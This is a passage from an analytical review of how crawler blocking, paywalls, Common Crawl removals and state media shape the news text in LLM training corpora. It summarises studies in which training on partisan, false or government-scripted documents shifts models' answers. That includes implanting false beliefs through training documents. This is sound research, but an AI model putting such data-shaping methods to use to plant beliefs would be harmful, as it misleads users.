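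Blocks that don't appear in robots.txt could matter as much. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two AI crawlers, to find sites that refused only the AI names. Anthropic's ClaudeBot was refused by 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites, so the gap found in robots.txt files was absent. There was a gap among sites that blocked both ClaudeBot and "anthropic-ai", at 16.9% against 9.8%, but Anthropic does not recognise the second name, so the ClaudeBot figures matter more for training. Of the sites that blocked both names, almost half of the reputable ones also refused both in robots.txt, compared with only one of the 56 misinformation sites. Hosting companies may be blocking crawlers for site owners who have never thought about it, though Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not test this.

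These hidden blocks make the result for ClaudeBot much less certain. In May 2025, 42.2% of reputable sites and 3.0% of misinformation sites disallowed it in robots.txt. Counting the sites that block it directly, roughly 42% to 67% of reputable sites and 26% to 29% of misinformation sites are closed to ClaudeBot, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The corpus in the example would then be 24% to 36% unreliable. Nobody ran the same test for CCBot, so it's unclear how much hidden blocks affect open corpora.

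### What changed in FineWeb

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared FineWeb's first release from 2020 with one from 2025, each larger than 170 billion tokens. Text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26% of tokens. Hyperpartisan text rose, but they give several figures for the rise.

| Basis of the figures | Hyperpartisan left | Hyperpartisan right | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
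| Media Bias/Fact Check, 2020 to 2025 | 18.9% to 22.4% | 19.3% to 24.8% | 38.2% to 47.2% |
| Audience scores, 2020 to 2025 | – | – | 27.7% to 31.0% |
| Discussion section, before and after 2023 | up 54.6% | up 43.5% | – |

The figures differ on which side grew faster. It was the right according to the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, but the left in the discussion section. The discussion figures seem to use audience scores too, yet they show about four times the 12% growth in the row above. The different periods may explain some of this, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't reconcile the numbers or state what the percentages are shares of. Hyperpartisan news can hardly make up 38% of all FineWeb when accurate news makes up less than half a percent, so these are probably shares of the text from rated sites. The rise from 27.7% to 31.0% is the safest figure to use because its classification is explicit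 and it is the smallest rise.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that rise "without inferring causation" and do not test whether blocking produced it, but the formula gives a rough idea of whether it could have. If high-factual outlets lost 48.3% of their text (the share of reputable sites that refused CCBot in May 2025) and all other sites lost 9.5% (the share of the top million that did), the high-factual share would fall from 0.46% to 0.26%, which matches the measured fall. With audience scores and the GPTBot rates, the hyperpartisan share would rise from 27.7% to 30.4%, close to the measured 31.0%. With the Media Bias/Fact Check leaning ratings, the combined share would rise from 38.2% to about 56%, far above the measured 47.2%.

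Blocking is therefore common enough to be a plausible cause of the decline, but this is weak evidence that it was. The blocking rates count sites and the FineWeb figures count tokens, so the two close matches may be coincidence. Common Crawl may also have changed which sites it visits, or other kinds of page may have multiplied faster than news. Yearly figures would help test this, because reputable outlets hardly blocked CCBot before September 2023. If blocking caused the decline, their share should have held fairly steady until then and dropped afterwards.

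### Whether outlet ratings are a fair yardstick

The studies by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti and by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues both relied on Media Bias/Fact Check, so their agreement doesn't show that its ratings are right. Its reviewers read at least 10 headlines and five stories per outlet, according to *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022). That minimum is a small sample for a newspaper that publishes dozens of stories a day.

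Other raters mostly give sites similar ratings. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compares the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that grades news sites, with a list compiled from other fact-checking and academic sources. On the 1,677 sites that both covered, their labels for untrustworthy sites had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A comparison of six sets of expert ratings also found them very similar, according to *Classification of worldwide news articles by perceived quality, 2018-2024* (2025). The blocking pattern doesn't depend on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings alone either. In *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024) report that about two-thirds of the sites with NewsGuard's top rating blocked AI models.

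This agreement makes it unlikely that the ratings reflect one organisation's quirks, but the raters could still share a bias. The categories also mix accuracy with political moderation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted a site as reputable only if it had high factual reporting and a label such as "Least Biased", "Left-Center" or "Pro-Science", so a firmly left-wing or right-wing magazine with an excellent record of accuracy would not qualify. Their comparison therefore shows that accurate, moderate outlets block AI crawlers more often than inaccurate ones, but not how often accurate partisan outlets do.

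The audience scores have a different problem, because they measure who shares a site rather than what it publishes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for word pairs that were unusually common on hyperpartisan sites. On left sites they found "Grants" with "NIH" (the US medical research agency) and "Student" with "Yale", and on right sites they found "Jesus" with "God". Some of the text they call hyperpartisan probably comes from universities and churches, which few people would call partisan media. More of this text would not necessarily make a corpus more politically extreme.

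These ratings apply to whole sites. An unreliable outlet may print correct football results and a reliable one may get a story wrong, so "35% unreliable" in the example does not mean that 35% of the articles are false. Site ratings are good enough to show that blocking is uneven, but estimating how much false text a model is trained on would require checking the articles.

### What partisan text does to a model

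Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. These contained left-wing, centrist and right-wing text, each of the three from both news sites and Reddit. They then had each model respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that scores social and economic views from −10 (liberal or left) to 10 (conservative or right).

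The models generally shifted toward the politics of the partisan text they were trained on, but most of the shifts were small. In the largest shift that Feng and colleagues highlight, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. On average, news changed RoBERTa's social score less than Reddit did (0.64 points against 1.60) but changed its economic score more (0.90 against 0.61). Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push the model to the ends of the scale. These results are mildly reassuring about blocking, although both models are tiny by today's standards.

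The partisan text also affected misinformation detection. When Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, those already trained on left-wing text flagged more false claims from right-wing media and fewer from left-wing media. The right-wing versions did the opposite. Overall accuracy fell from 88.8% for the original model to 86.0% for the version trained on right-wing Reddit posts.

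The questionnaire is a weak instrument. Feng and colleagues themselves mention its vague statements and complaints that it has a libertarian bias. According to the research review in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026), later work confirms that assistant models lean left, but also finds that earlier tests overstated the lean and that small changes in question format can shift it substantially.

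For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from four pretraining corpora and two post-training corpora, and had language models label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. In Dolma 3, the main pretraining corpus of the open model OLMo 3, 3.84% of documents leaned left and 2.17% leaned right, a ratio of 1.77 to 1. The ratio was 2.27 in RefinedWeb and 2.55 in the Pile, an older open corpus. The labels probably miss some left-leaning text, because the classifier recognised 59% of left-leaning articles and 75% of right-leaning ones in a test set of news articles.

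Blocking alone would probably not reverse this imbalance. If Dolma 3 lost 19.6% of its left-leaning documents and 4.1% of its right-leaning ones, matching the blocking rates based on Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents would fall from 1.77 to about 1.48. The actual drop may be smaller, since much political text comes from blogs and other sites that may block crawlers less often than news outlets do.

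Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models trained on them. They gave each model 239 policy statements in 72 versions, sampled 30 answers per version, and scored the models and the training documents on eight issues such as migration and welfare. The two sets of scores correlated strongly, at 0.88 on average. The correlation was weaker and not statistically significant for Pythia, the model trained on the Pile.

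Even a correlation this high does not prove that models absorb the politics of their corpora. Each correlation rests on only eight issues. The pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown causation. The similarity between corpora may be more useful for understanding the effect of blocking. Despite their different sources and filters, the corpora took the same side on every issue and differed mainly in how strongly.

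*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from newer models. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3, an open-weight model, on articles about the same 52,304 subjects from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, has more right-leaning content than Wikipedia. Each model then debated simulated users of different political orientations, and the researchers recorded how often it accepted or amplified a user's argument.

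After training on Wikipedia, the 8-billion-parameter model was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. After training on Grokipedia, it was 1.2 points more likely to adopt the right-wing user's. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap in favour of the left-wing user was 8.6 points after Wikipedia and 0.1 after Grokipedia. This is good evidence that slanted text can change how a model treats political arguments. But the experiment measured willingness to accept a user's argument, not the model's own consistent answers, and it replaced every training article with a version from another source. In FineWeb, the hyperpartisan share, based on audience scores, rose by only about three percentage points. None of these experiments tested a change that small, or compared a model trained with news sites to one trained without them.

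Post-training can also change how a model answers political questions. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in the examples that taught OLMo 3 to follow instructions, a stronger skew than Ceron and colleagues found in any pretraining corpus. But according to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), post-training leaves partisan structure from pretraining intact in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence is a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats.

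False text has a clearer effect than slanted text, at least on direct questions. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with versions trained on matching true documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. When the models had to use the same fact to make a choice in a game, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

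Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Some models did not retain the posts' inflated number but still generated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Misleading wording led to the same claim even when the researchers kept the number in the training text at 24. A news outlet's wording can therefore lead a model to generate misleading claims even when the article's figures are accurate.

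## Paywalled journalism

Language models have been trained on paywalled articles from many newspapers, at least those published before 2024, because some paywalls hide the text from human readers but still send it to crawlers. The missing articles are mostly recent, and some AI companies can license them.

### Two kinds of paywall

The regional newspaper might charge for its article about the hospital closure. Its server can check whether a visitor subscribes before it sends the text. Non-subscribers then receive only a teaser, perhaps a headline, an opening paragraph and an invitation to pay. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, doesn't log in to websites, so it saves only the teaser. If the teaser passes the corpus builder's filters, a model might learn that the hospital is closing but not that its emergency department will stay open.

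The server can instead send everyone the full article, along with a script that hides it from non-subscribers. This is convenient for a newspaper that gives readers a few free articles a month or wants search engines to index its text. On many news sites, readers briefly see the whole article before their browser runs the script. CCBot never runs the script, so it saves the complete text. FineWeb's extraction program works on the saved HTML rather than the displayed page, so it would probably keep the article.

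Some paywalled newspaper sites send the full article and hide it with a script, while others withhold the text from non-subscribers. Readers see much the same thing on both, so a paywall is little evidence of whether a newspaper's articles are in a corpus. A researcher can find out which kind a site uses now by loading a page with scripts switched off, but the newspaper may have used the other kind when Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, visited.

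### What *The Atlantic* found in the archive

In November 2025, Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* reported that Common Crawl held millions of articles from publications that charge readers, including *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Atlantic* itself. In its summary of the investigation, the marketing news site PPC Land attributes these captures to paywalls that depend on scripts. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *Times* counted at least 16 million unique records from its own websites in Common Crawl. We can't tell from that count how many were complete subscriber-only articles.

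Reisner also compared the archive with what Common Crawl had told publishers about removing their work. The *Times* asked for removal in July 2023, and that November a *Times* spokesperson said the paper was pleased that Common Crawl had complied. Reisner still found many *Times* articles in the archive. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rightholders, made a similar request in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about half of its members' content was gone. Common Crawl told other publishers that removal was 50% complete, then 70%, then 80%.

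The archive's file records do not support those figures. According to PPC Land, Reisner found no content file with a modification date after 2016. Common Crawl has added new crawls since then, so this presumably means that nobody has altered existing files. However, Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained *Times* articles. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its articles were gone.

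On the day the investigation appeared, Common Crawl's director replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025). He denied lying to publishers and said that CCBot does not go "behind paywalls", log in or use any method designed to evade access restrictions. He explained that editing a finished archive file would break its integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools and indexes.

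Much of this is compatible with what Reisner found. If a server sends the full text of an article to every visitor, CCBot can collect it without logging in or evading anything. Skrenta does not discuss this case, and his claim that Common Crawl does not scrape paywalled material is true only if "paywalled" means text that the server withholds. His account of the file format also supports Reisner's main point about removal, because it implies that the old articles are still there. That account is hard to reconcile with the percentages that publishers received, and Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where those came from.

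The hidden index entries could easily mislead a researcher, who may search the index for a newspaper and find nothing even though its articles are in the archive files that corpus builders download.

### The registry and the publishers' letters

In September 2025, Common Crawl announced an Opt-Out Registry that would list every legal request from a publisher, because many people who used the archive did not know about these requests (Common Crawl, 2025). The registry doesn't remove anything from old crawls, and each corpus builder decides whether to drop the listed sites.

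Publishers objected that the notice was too weak. In April 2026 the News Media Alliance, a trade body for American newspapers and magazines, complained in a letter to Skrenta, *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), that some members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removal. It pointed out that the registry contains no instruction to leave the listed content alone, and that Common Crawl's terms reserve the right to remove any content at any time. The alliance asked Common Crawl to delete articles on request and to prohibit the use of its archive for AI. CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that opted out through the letter, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

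A second trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter that became public in June. The group demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting, storing and sharing members' protected content, including subscriber-only articles (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). The group said Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed that it was complying with a request, then said after a long delay that the cost of solving technical problems prevented it from doing so. The group's lawyers were examining whether such statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

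The two sides also disagree about who should act first. Digital Content Next argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so Common Crawl should have asked permission before copying anything. Skrenta declined to comment on the letter, but he had told Reisner that publishers who didn't want their work on the internet shouldn't have put it there. Common Crawl's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes its work on technical standards that let sites state their preferences, which still leaves publishers to act first.

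If Common Crawl stopped visiting the publishers' sites, as they demand, it would miss the articles they publish afterwards. If it also deleted their old articles, anyone building a training corpus from the archive would lose those too. Deletion would not remove articles from the corpora that people have already made from Common Crawl. There are more than 50 of these, including C4, FineWeb and DCLM, and PPC Land reports that they have been downloaded tens of millions of times.

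### Why the loss falls on recent reporting

Anyone can still download the old crawls after a site blocks CCBot, as Search Engine Journal's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* notes. A block therefore limits what a new model can learn about 2025 far more than what it can learn about 2018.

Suppose the regional newspaper published the same number of articles every year from 2013 to 2026, and CCBot captured the same share of them each year until the newspaper blocked it at the start of 2024. A corpus built from all the crawls would lack three of the 14 years, or about 21% of the newspaper's text that it would otherwise contain. It would have none of the newspaper's own reports on a hospital closure in 2025. An audit that averages over all years would therefore understate the loss for recent events.

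This loss began in late 2023 or later for most of the reputable sites that block CCBot, judging by the snapshots that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues collected. Those sites include free ones, so the timing may differ for paywalled newspapers. Corpus builders who use the registry or current robots.txt files to remove blocked sites from old crawls will lose those sites' earlier articles as well. Some publishers now block the Internet Archive too, which limits another source of old copies.

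Skrenta told Reisner that losing any one publication matters little: "Whatever you're saying, other people are saying too, on other sites." This is plausible for a presidential speech, which hundreds of outlets report, but less so for the hospital closure if only one reporter attended the meetings and read the accounts. Other sites may repeat the main fact but will probably omit much of the detail.

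### Copies that do not come from Common Crawl

Commercial developers have other sources. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a filing in the case that the *Times* and other publishers brought, says the company trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on datasets it built from other websites. Both included some news articles.

PayAuthors' *News publishers' summary-judgment brief alleges Microsoft sold OpenAI a copy* (2026) reports the publishers' claim that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index between 2019 and 2022, then secretly ran a crawler for OpenAI. The publishers also say that an OpenAI researcher told co-founder Greg Brockman about "a hack to get ...". The court has not ruled on these allegations. If they are true, OpenAI could have had a newspaper's text even if the newspaper blocked CCBot and, later, OpenAI's own crawler.

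Developers can also get old articles without a crawler, from copies that neither kind of website paywall protects. According to PPC Land's account of the court filings, the publishers say OpenAI obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million *Times* articles, nearly everything the newspaper published from January 1987 to June 2007. The collection's licence allowed only non-commercial language research, education and technology development.

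AI companies may also be able to buy recent text. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that news publishers accuse Brave, a browser and search company, of selling scraped articles to leading AI companies as training data. This is another untested allegation, but it shows why a list of the crawlers a newspaper blocks is not enough to determine whether an AI company has its articles.

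### What licences add

A licence can give one company articles that its competitors cannot lawfully collect, as with *The Wall Street Journal*'s deal with OpenAI. PPC Land reports that the *Times* has sued three AI companies and licensed its work to a fourth. A licence can also cover text that the server withholds from non-subscribers, because the publisher can send articles directly to the company.

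The gap is probably widest for open corpora. Their builders generally can't use these licences, and many depend entirely on Common Crawl, whose crawler, CCBot, publishers are especially likely to block. PPC Land reports that by late 2025 CCBot had overtaken OpenAI's GPTBot as the crawler that the 1,000 most visited websites block most often.

An AI company's deal with a news publisher doesn't necessarily allow training. Display rights let the company retrieve articles and show summaries, quotations or links when someone asks a question. Training rights let it put articles in a training corpus, where they can affect answers even when the system looks nothing up. If the company has only display rights, its chatbot may still correctly answer a question about yesterday's news using a newspaper that the underlying model has never been trained on.

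Some publishers have announced deals that let AI companies both show summaries of their work and train models on it. Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild*, said in December 2023 that its deal with OpenAI covered model training and summaries in ChatGPT, including summaries of paywalled articles. In May 2025 *The New York Times* said that Amazon could display summaries and short excerpts of its work and train Amazon's own models on it. *The Washington Post* said its April 2025 deal with OpenAI covered summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT, but that description doesn't specify whether the contract also permits training.

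When a newspaper and OpenAI announce a deal without making clear whether it covers training, the newspaper's robots.txt file can help. A newspaper that blocks GPTBot, which collects training data, but admits OpenAI's search crawler is probably allowing display only. This inference fails if the newspaper sends its articles to OpenAI directly, because OpenAI then doesn't need to crawl the site.

### Which articles are missing, and what an audit can establish

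The result depends on how the paywall works, when the article appeared and who is building the corpus.

| Paywalled article | Corpus made from Common Crawl | Company with a training licence | Company without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server withholds the text | Teaser at most | Full text, if the licence covers it | Teaser at most, unless it has another copy |
| A script hides the text; CCBot visited before the site blocked it | Often the full text | Often the full text | Often the full text, through Common Crawl |
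| A script hides the text; the article appeared after the site blocked AI crawlers | Missing, apart from copies on other sites | Full text, if the licence covers it | Missing if it obeys the block and has no other copy |

The second row can't be stronger than "often" because CCBot collects only a sample of a site's pages, and later filters may remove those pages. The third row also assumes that the site blocks every company without a licence, but many sites block only some crawlers.

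Auditors can check the first column because FineWeb records each document's web address. They can count a newspaper's articles by year and see whether each one is complete or only a teaser. The other two columns describe corpora that outsiders can't open, so a public audit can't establish which paywalled articles a closed model was trained on, whether the company removed publishers that later opted out, or whether it trained on any licensed articles.

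The court case shows how much more an investigator can learn with access to a company's data. The publishers' experts looked for *Times* articles in the defendants' copies by matching sequences of words. For the newspaper's strongest claims, at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences had to appear in the copy, and the two texts had to share 16 consecutive words. The experts contend that OpenAI trained on about 6.3 million (58%) of 10.8 million articles across all the publishers in the case. OpenAI argues that there is no evidence that it copied the rest.

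Questioning the finished model would have given a different impression. Researchers can test whether a model recalls particular *Times* articles, but a model can train on an article without being able to recite it. Experts for three of the publisher groups used more than 250 million prompts, and models and settings that ordinary users don't have. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles. OpenAI cites the figure as evidence that its models rarely reproduce their training text. If the experts' estimate of 58% is roughly right, a model's failure to recite an article is very weak evidence that the article was missing from its corpus.

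## State-controlled media and the withdrawal of public broadcasters

State-funded news is usually free to read, so paywalls seldom keep it out of training corpora, but some public broadcasters, including the BBC, now block crawlers. Government-controlled outlets seem mostly to have stayed open, and by mid-2025 they supplied 93% of the English state-media pages in FineWeb. Researchers have shown that adding government-scripted news to a model's training data makes its answers more favorable to that government. It is much less clear how losing the BBC's pages affects what a model learns.

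### Matching pages to broadcasters

The 93% figure comes from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, for which Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) built WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles in 114 languages. They took their list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that sorts state and public media into seven grades based on funding, ownership and editorial control. They merged the three most controlled grades into "controlled" and the other four into "independent".

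They then asked a language model for the web address of each newspaper, channel and station, and checked the answers by hand, which gave 1,183 addresses. They extracted every page on these domains from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, and kept only countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000. The method finds a broadcaster's own pages but misses copies on other sites.

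The 118 million articles include repeats, because FineWeb removes duplicates only within each crawl. The English part has 79 million pages but only 21 million distinct addresses, so each address appears almost four times on average. Li and colleagues keep the repeats because a model trained on FineWeb would be trained on them too.

"Controlled" describes who has power over an outlet, and much of what these outlets publish is not propaganda. The sample articles include a football report from a Qatari newspaper and a notice about an Afrobeats album from a South African news site. The class also includes Al Jazeera and the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Europe. The agency accounts for about 9.2 million English pages, more than all of Russia's state outlets (8.3 million). State Media Monitor moved it from independent to controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues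 apply the 2025 grades to every year.

### Two jumps with different causes

State-controlled outlets accounted for 39% of English state-media pages in the first crawl of 2013 and 93% in the study's last crawl, from mid-2025. Most of the rise came in two jumps.

In 2016 the share of controlled pages rose from 36% to 60% between two crawls about four weeks apart. The number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to more controlled content, which is correct as a description of the corpus. But state outlets are unlikely to have doubled their output in a month, and a change in which addresses Common Crawl visited seems a better explanation.

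Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to publishers opting out, because the number of independent pages fell several-fold while the number of controlled pages changed far less. They date the jump to late 2024, but their figures for single crawls show an earlier rise in the controlled share, from about 70% to 81% around the start of 2024, and another from 85% to 91% between February and March 2025. The earlier rise fits the snapshots collected by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, which show many reputable news sites beginning to refuse CCBot between September 2023 and January 2024.

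Multiplying out the percentages gives a rough count of pages at the two ends of the period.

| | First crawl, 2013 | Last crawl, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All English pages | 215 million | 197 million |
| Share from state media | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Pages from controlled outlets | about 300,000 | about 350,000 |
| Pages from independent outlets | about 470,000 | about 21,000 |

Controlled outlets had only slightly more pages in 2025 than in 2013. Their count reached roughly a million per crawl in early 2017 and then fell back, which undid the first jump. Independent outlets lost about 95% of their pages. Had they kept their 2013 page counts, the controlled share in 2025 would have been a little over 40%. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the loss of independent outlets' pages rather than an increase in state propaganda in English corpora.

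Opt-outs are a plausible explanation, but the evidence is indirect, because Li and colleagues inferred them from page counts and did not check robots.txt files. The best support is the BBC's view, quoted in *Some suggestions to improve robots.txt* (Needham and O'Hanlon, 2024), that scraping its content without permission to train AI is not in the public interest. The BBC had by then taken steps to keep out crawlers, including Common Crawl's. British outlets account for 6.35 million of the independent English pages, so the BBC's opt-out alone could remove a lot of text. The evidence for other broadcasters is weaker. Australia's ABC, France 24 and Radio France blocked OpenAI's GPTBot in August 2023, according to The Star's *Fearing 'pillaging', news outlets block an OpenAI bot* (2023), but a site that blocks only GPTBot remains open to Common Crawl's CCBot. Researchers could use Common Crawl's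 archived robots.txt files to date each broadcaster's block and compare it with the broadcaster's page count.

Relabelling outlets with State Media Monitor's 2022 grades changes the result only slightly. The controlled share rises from 33% to 82%, a gain of 49 percentage points instead of 54. Neither version uses the grade each outlet had at the time of the crawl. The address list is also current, so outlets that have changed domain may be missing from early crawls.

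State media are a small and shrinking part of English web text, whichever labels one uses. They fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages, after a peak of about 0.6% in early 2017. Their share of news text would be more useful, but Li and colleagues did not calculate it. English-language models are also trained on a great deal of private journalism, though accurate private outlets block crawlers more often than inaccurate ones.

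### Smaller languages

In some languages, a few state outlets supply a noticeable part of all web content. The table shows their share of all pages in FineWeb-2, whose data ends in mid-2024.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of those, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
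| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Many of the remaining Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian pages come from outlets without a grade, so the percentages don't give a complete split. Controlled outlets account for about 10% of all Uyghur pages. Some of those pages may come from the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia, which publishes in Uyghur and belongs to the agency that State Media Monitor regraded.

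Russian and Chinese state outlets publish far more, but their share of pages is smaller because everyone else publishes far more in those languages too. A withdrawal would matter most in languages where public broadcasters are prominent. If the outlets behind the Scottish Gaelic pages all refused crawlers, a new corpus would lose about one in sixteen pages in the language, and few private newspapers could replace them.

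### Chinese state text in the corpora

Counting a broadcaster's pages doesn't show whether they influence a model. Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated that question in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), which reports six linked studies, five of them about China. They used two sources of text that the Chinese government had demonstrably shaped, which they call "state-coordinated media". One was 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government. The other was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

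In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences, using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two documents share no sequences and 1 when they have the same sequences in the same proportions. They set the threshold for a match at 0.2, because a web page usually contains advertisements and other text besides the article. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents matched (1.64%). Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, between 3.3% and 24.0% matched, depending on the keyword.

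Waight and colleagues report that this is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because they found state text by its wording wherever it appeared but counted Wikipedia only by its web address. When they also matched Wikipedia by wording, state text was 12 times as common.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest were on other sites that had copied or reused the wording. Documents from the known domains therefore made up about 0.2% of the corpus (12% of 1.64%), the same share that Li and colleagues found by matching domains in a different Chinese corpus. The two teams used different lists, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests how much a search by domain can miss. A corpus builder who deleted every state outlet would probably keep most of the state's wording.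 Republication could also reduce how much text is lost when public broadcasters withdraw, if other sites copy the BBC as freely as they copy state media.

Commercial corpora are closed, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised state-coordinated text. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from the rest of CulturaX, and a similar number typical of the rest. They gave each model the first ten words and counted a phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was a near copy of the real ending. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. By the team's estimate, the state phrases were less predictable than the ordinary ones, so the models didn't complete them simply because they were easier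 to guess. This is good evidence that the companies trained on state-coordinated wording, though it can't show how much they used or which sites it came from.

### What extra state text does to a model

The third study is the only one of the six that changes a model's training. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

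- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- a random sample of CulturaX without state-coordinated text.

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every copy the same English training in following instructions. They then asked each copy 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a Llama 2 model that had the same instruction training but no extra Chinese text.

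After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. All three sets of documents made its answers more favourable, so part of the change comes from training on Chinese web text of any kind. The scripted articles had a stronger effect than the other two sets, including state-controlled news about similar subjects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 ordinary web documents answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered that "China is a democratic country".

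The effect also spread to other languages. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore tokens, with the simplified Chinese of the training text. It was smaller in Korean, and English answers also changed.

This experiment shows that state text can cause the change, but the change would probably be smaller in a commercial model. The scripted articles came at the end of training, when new text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2 had read little other Chinese that could offset them. In a commercial corpus, the articles would be mixed with hundreds of billions of other tokens. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, and they say they don't know how closely their setup resembles commercial training.

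### The same question in two languages

If a model draws more on Chinese text when it answers in Chinese, it should describe the Chinese government more favorably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, which tested this on commercial models, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so that the judges, nine research assistants, could not tell which language each was originally in. The judges then chose the answer that reflected better on its subject. They chose the originally Chinese answer 75.3% of the time for 70 questions about China and 52.8% of the time for 191 questions about other subjects, which was no different from guessing.

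A larger set of questions, with a language model judging the answers, gave similar results for four models. The Chinese-language answer about China was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Each company's larger model had the larger gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but their Chinese answers about Britain and the United States were not consistently more favourable.

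Researchers' questions may differ from those of ordinary users, so the fifth study used 952 real questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Most came from ChatGPT conversation logs and the rest from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. This restriction excludes widely shared languages such as Spanish, which mix the output of many media systems. Waight and colleagues put about 134 questions per country to four models, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index. The less free a country's press, the more the national-language answers favoured its government. In the freest countries there was little difference, or the national-language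 answers were slightly more critical. The pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and it did not appear for questions about the United States and China.

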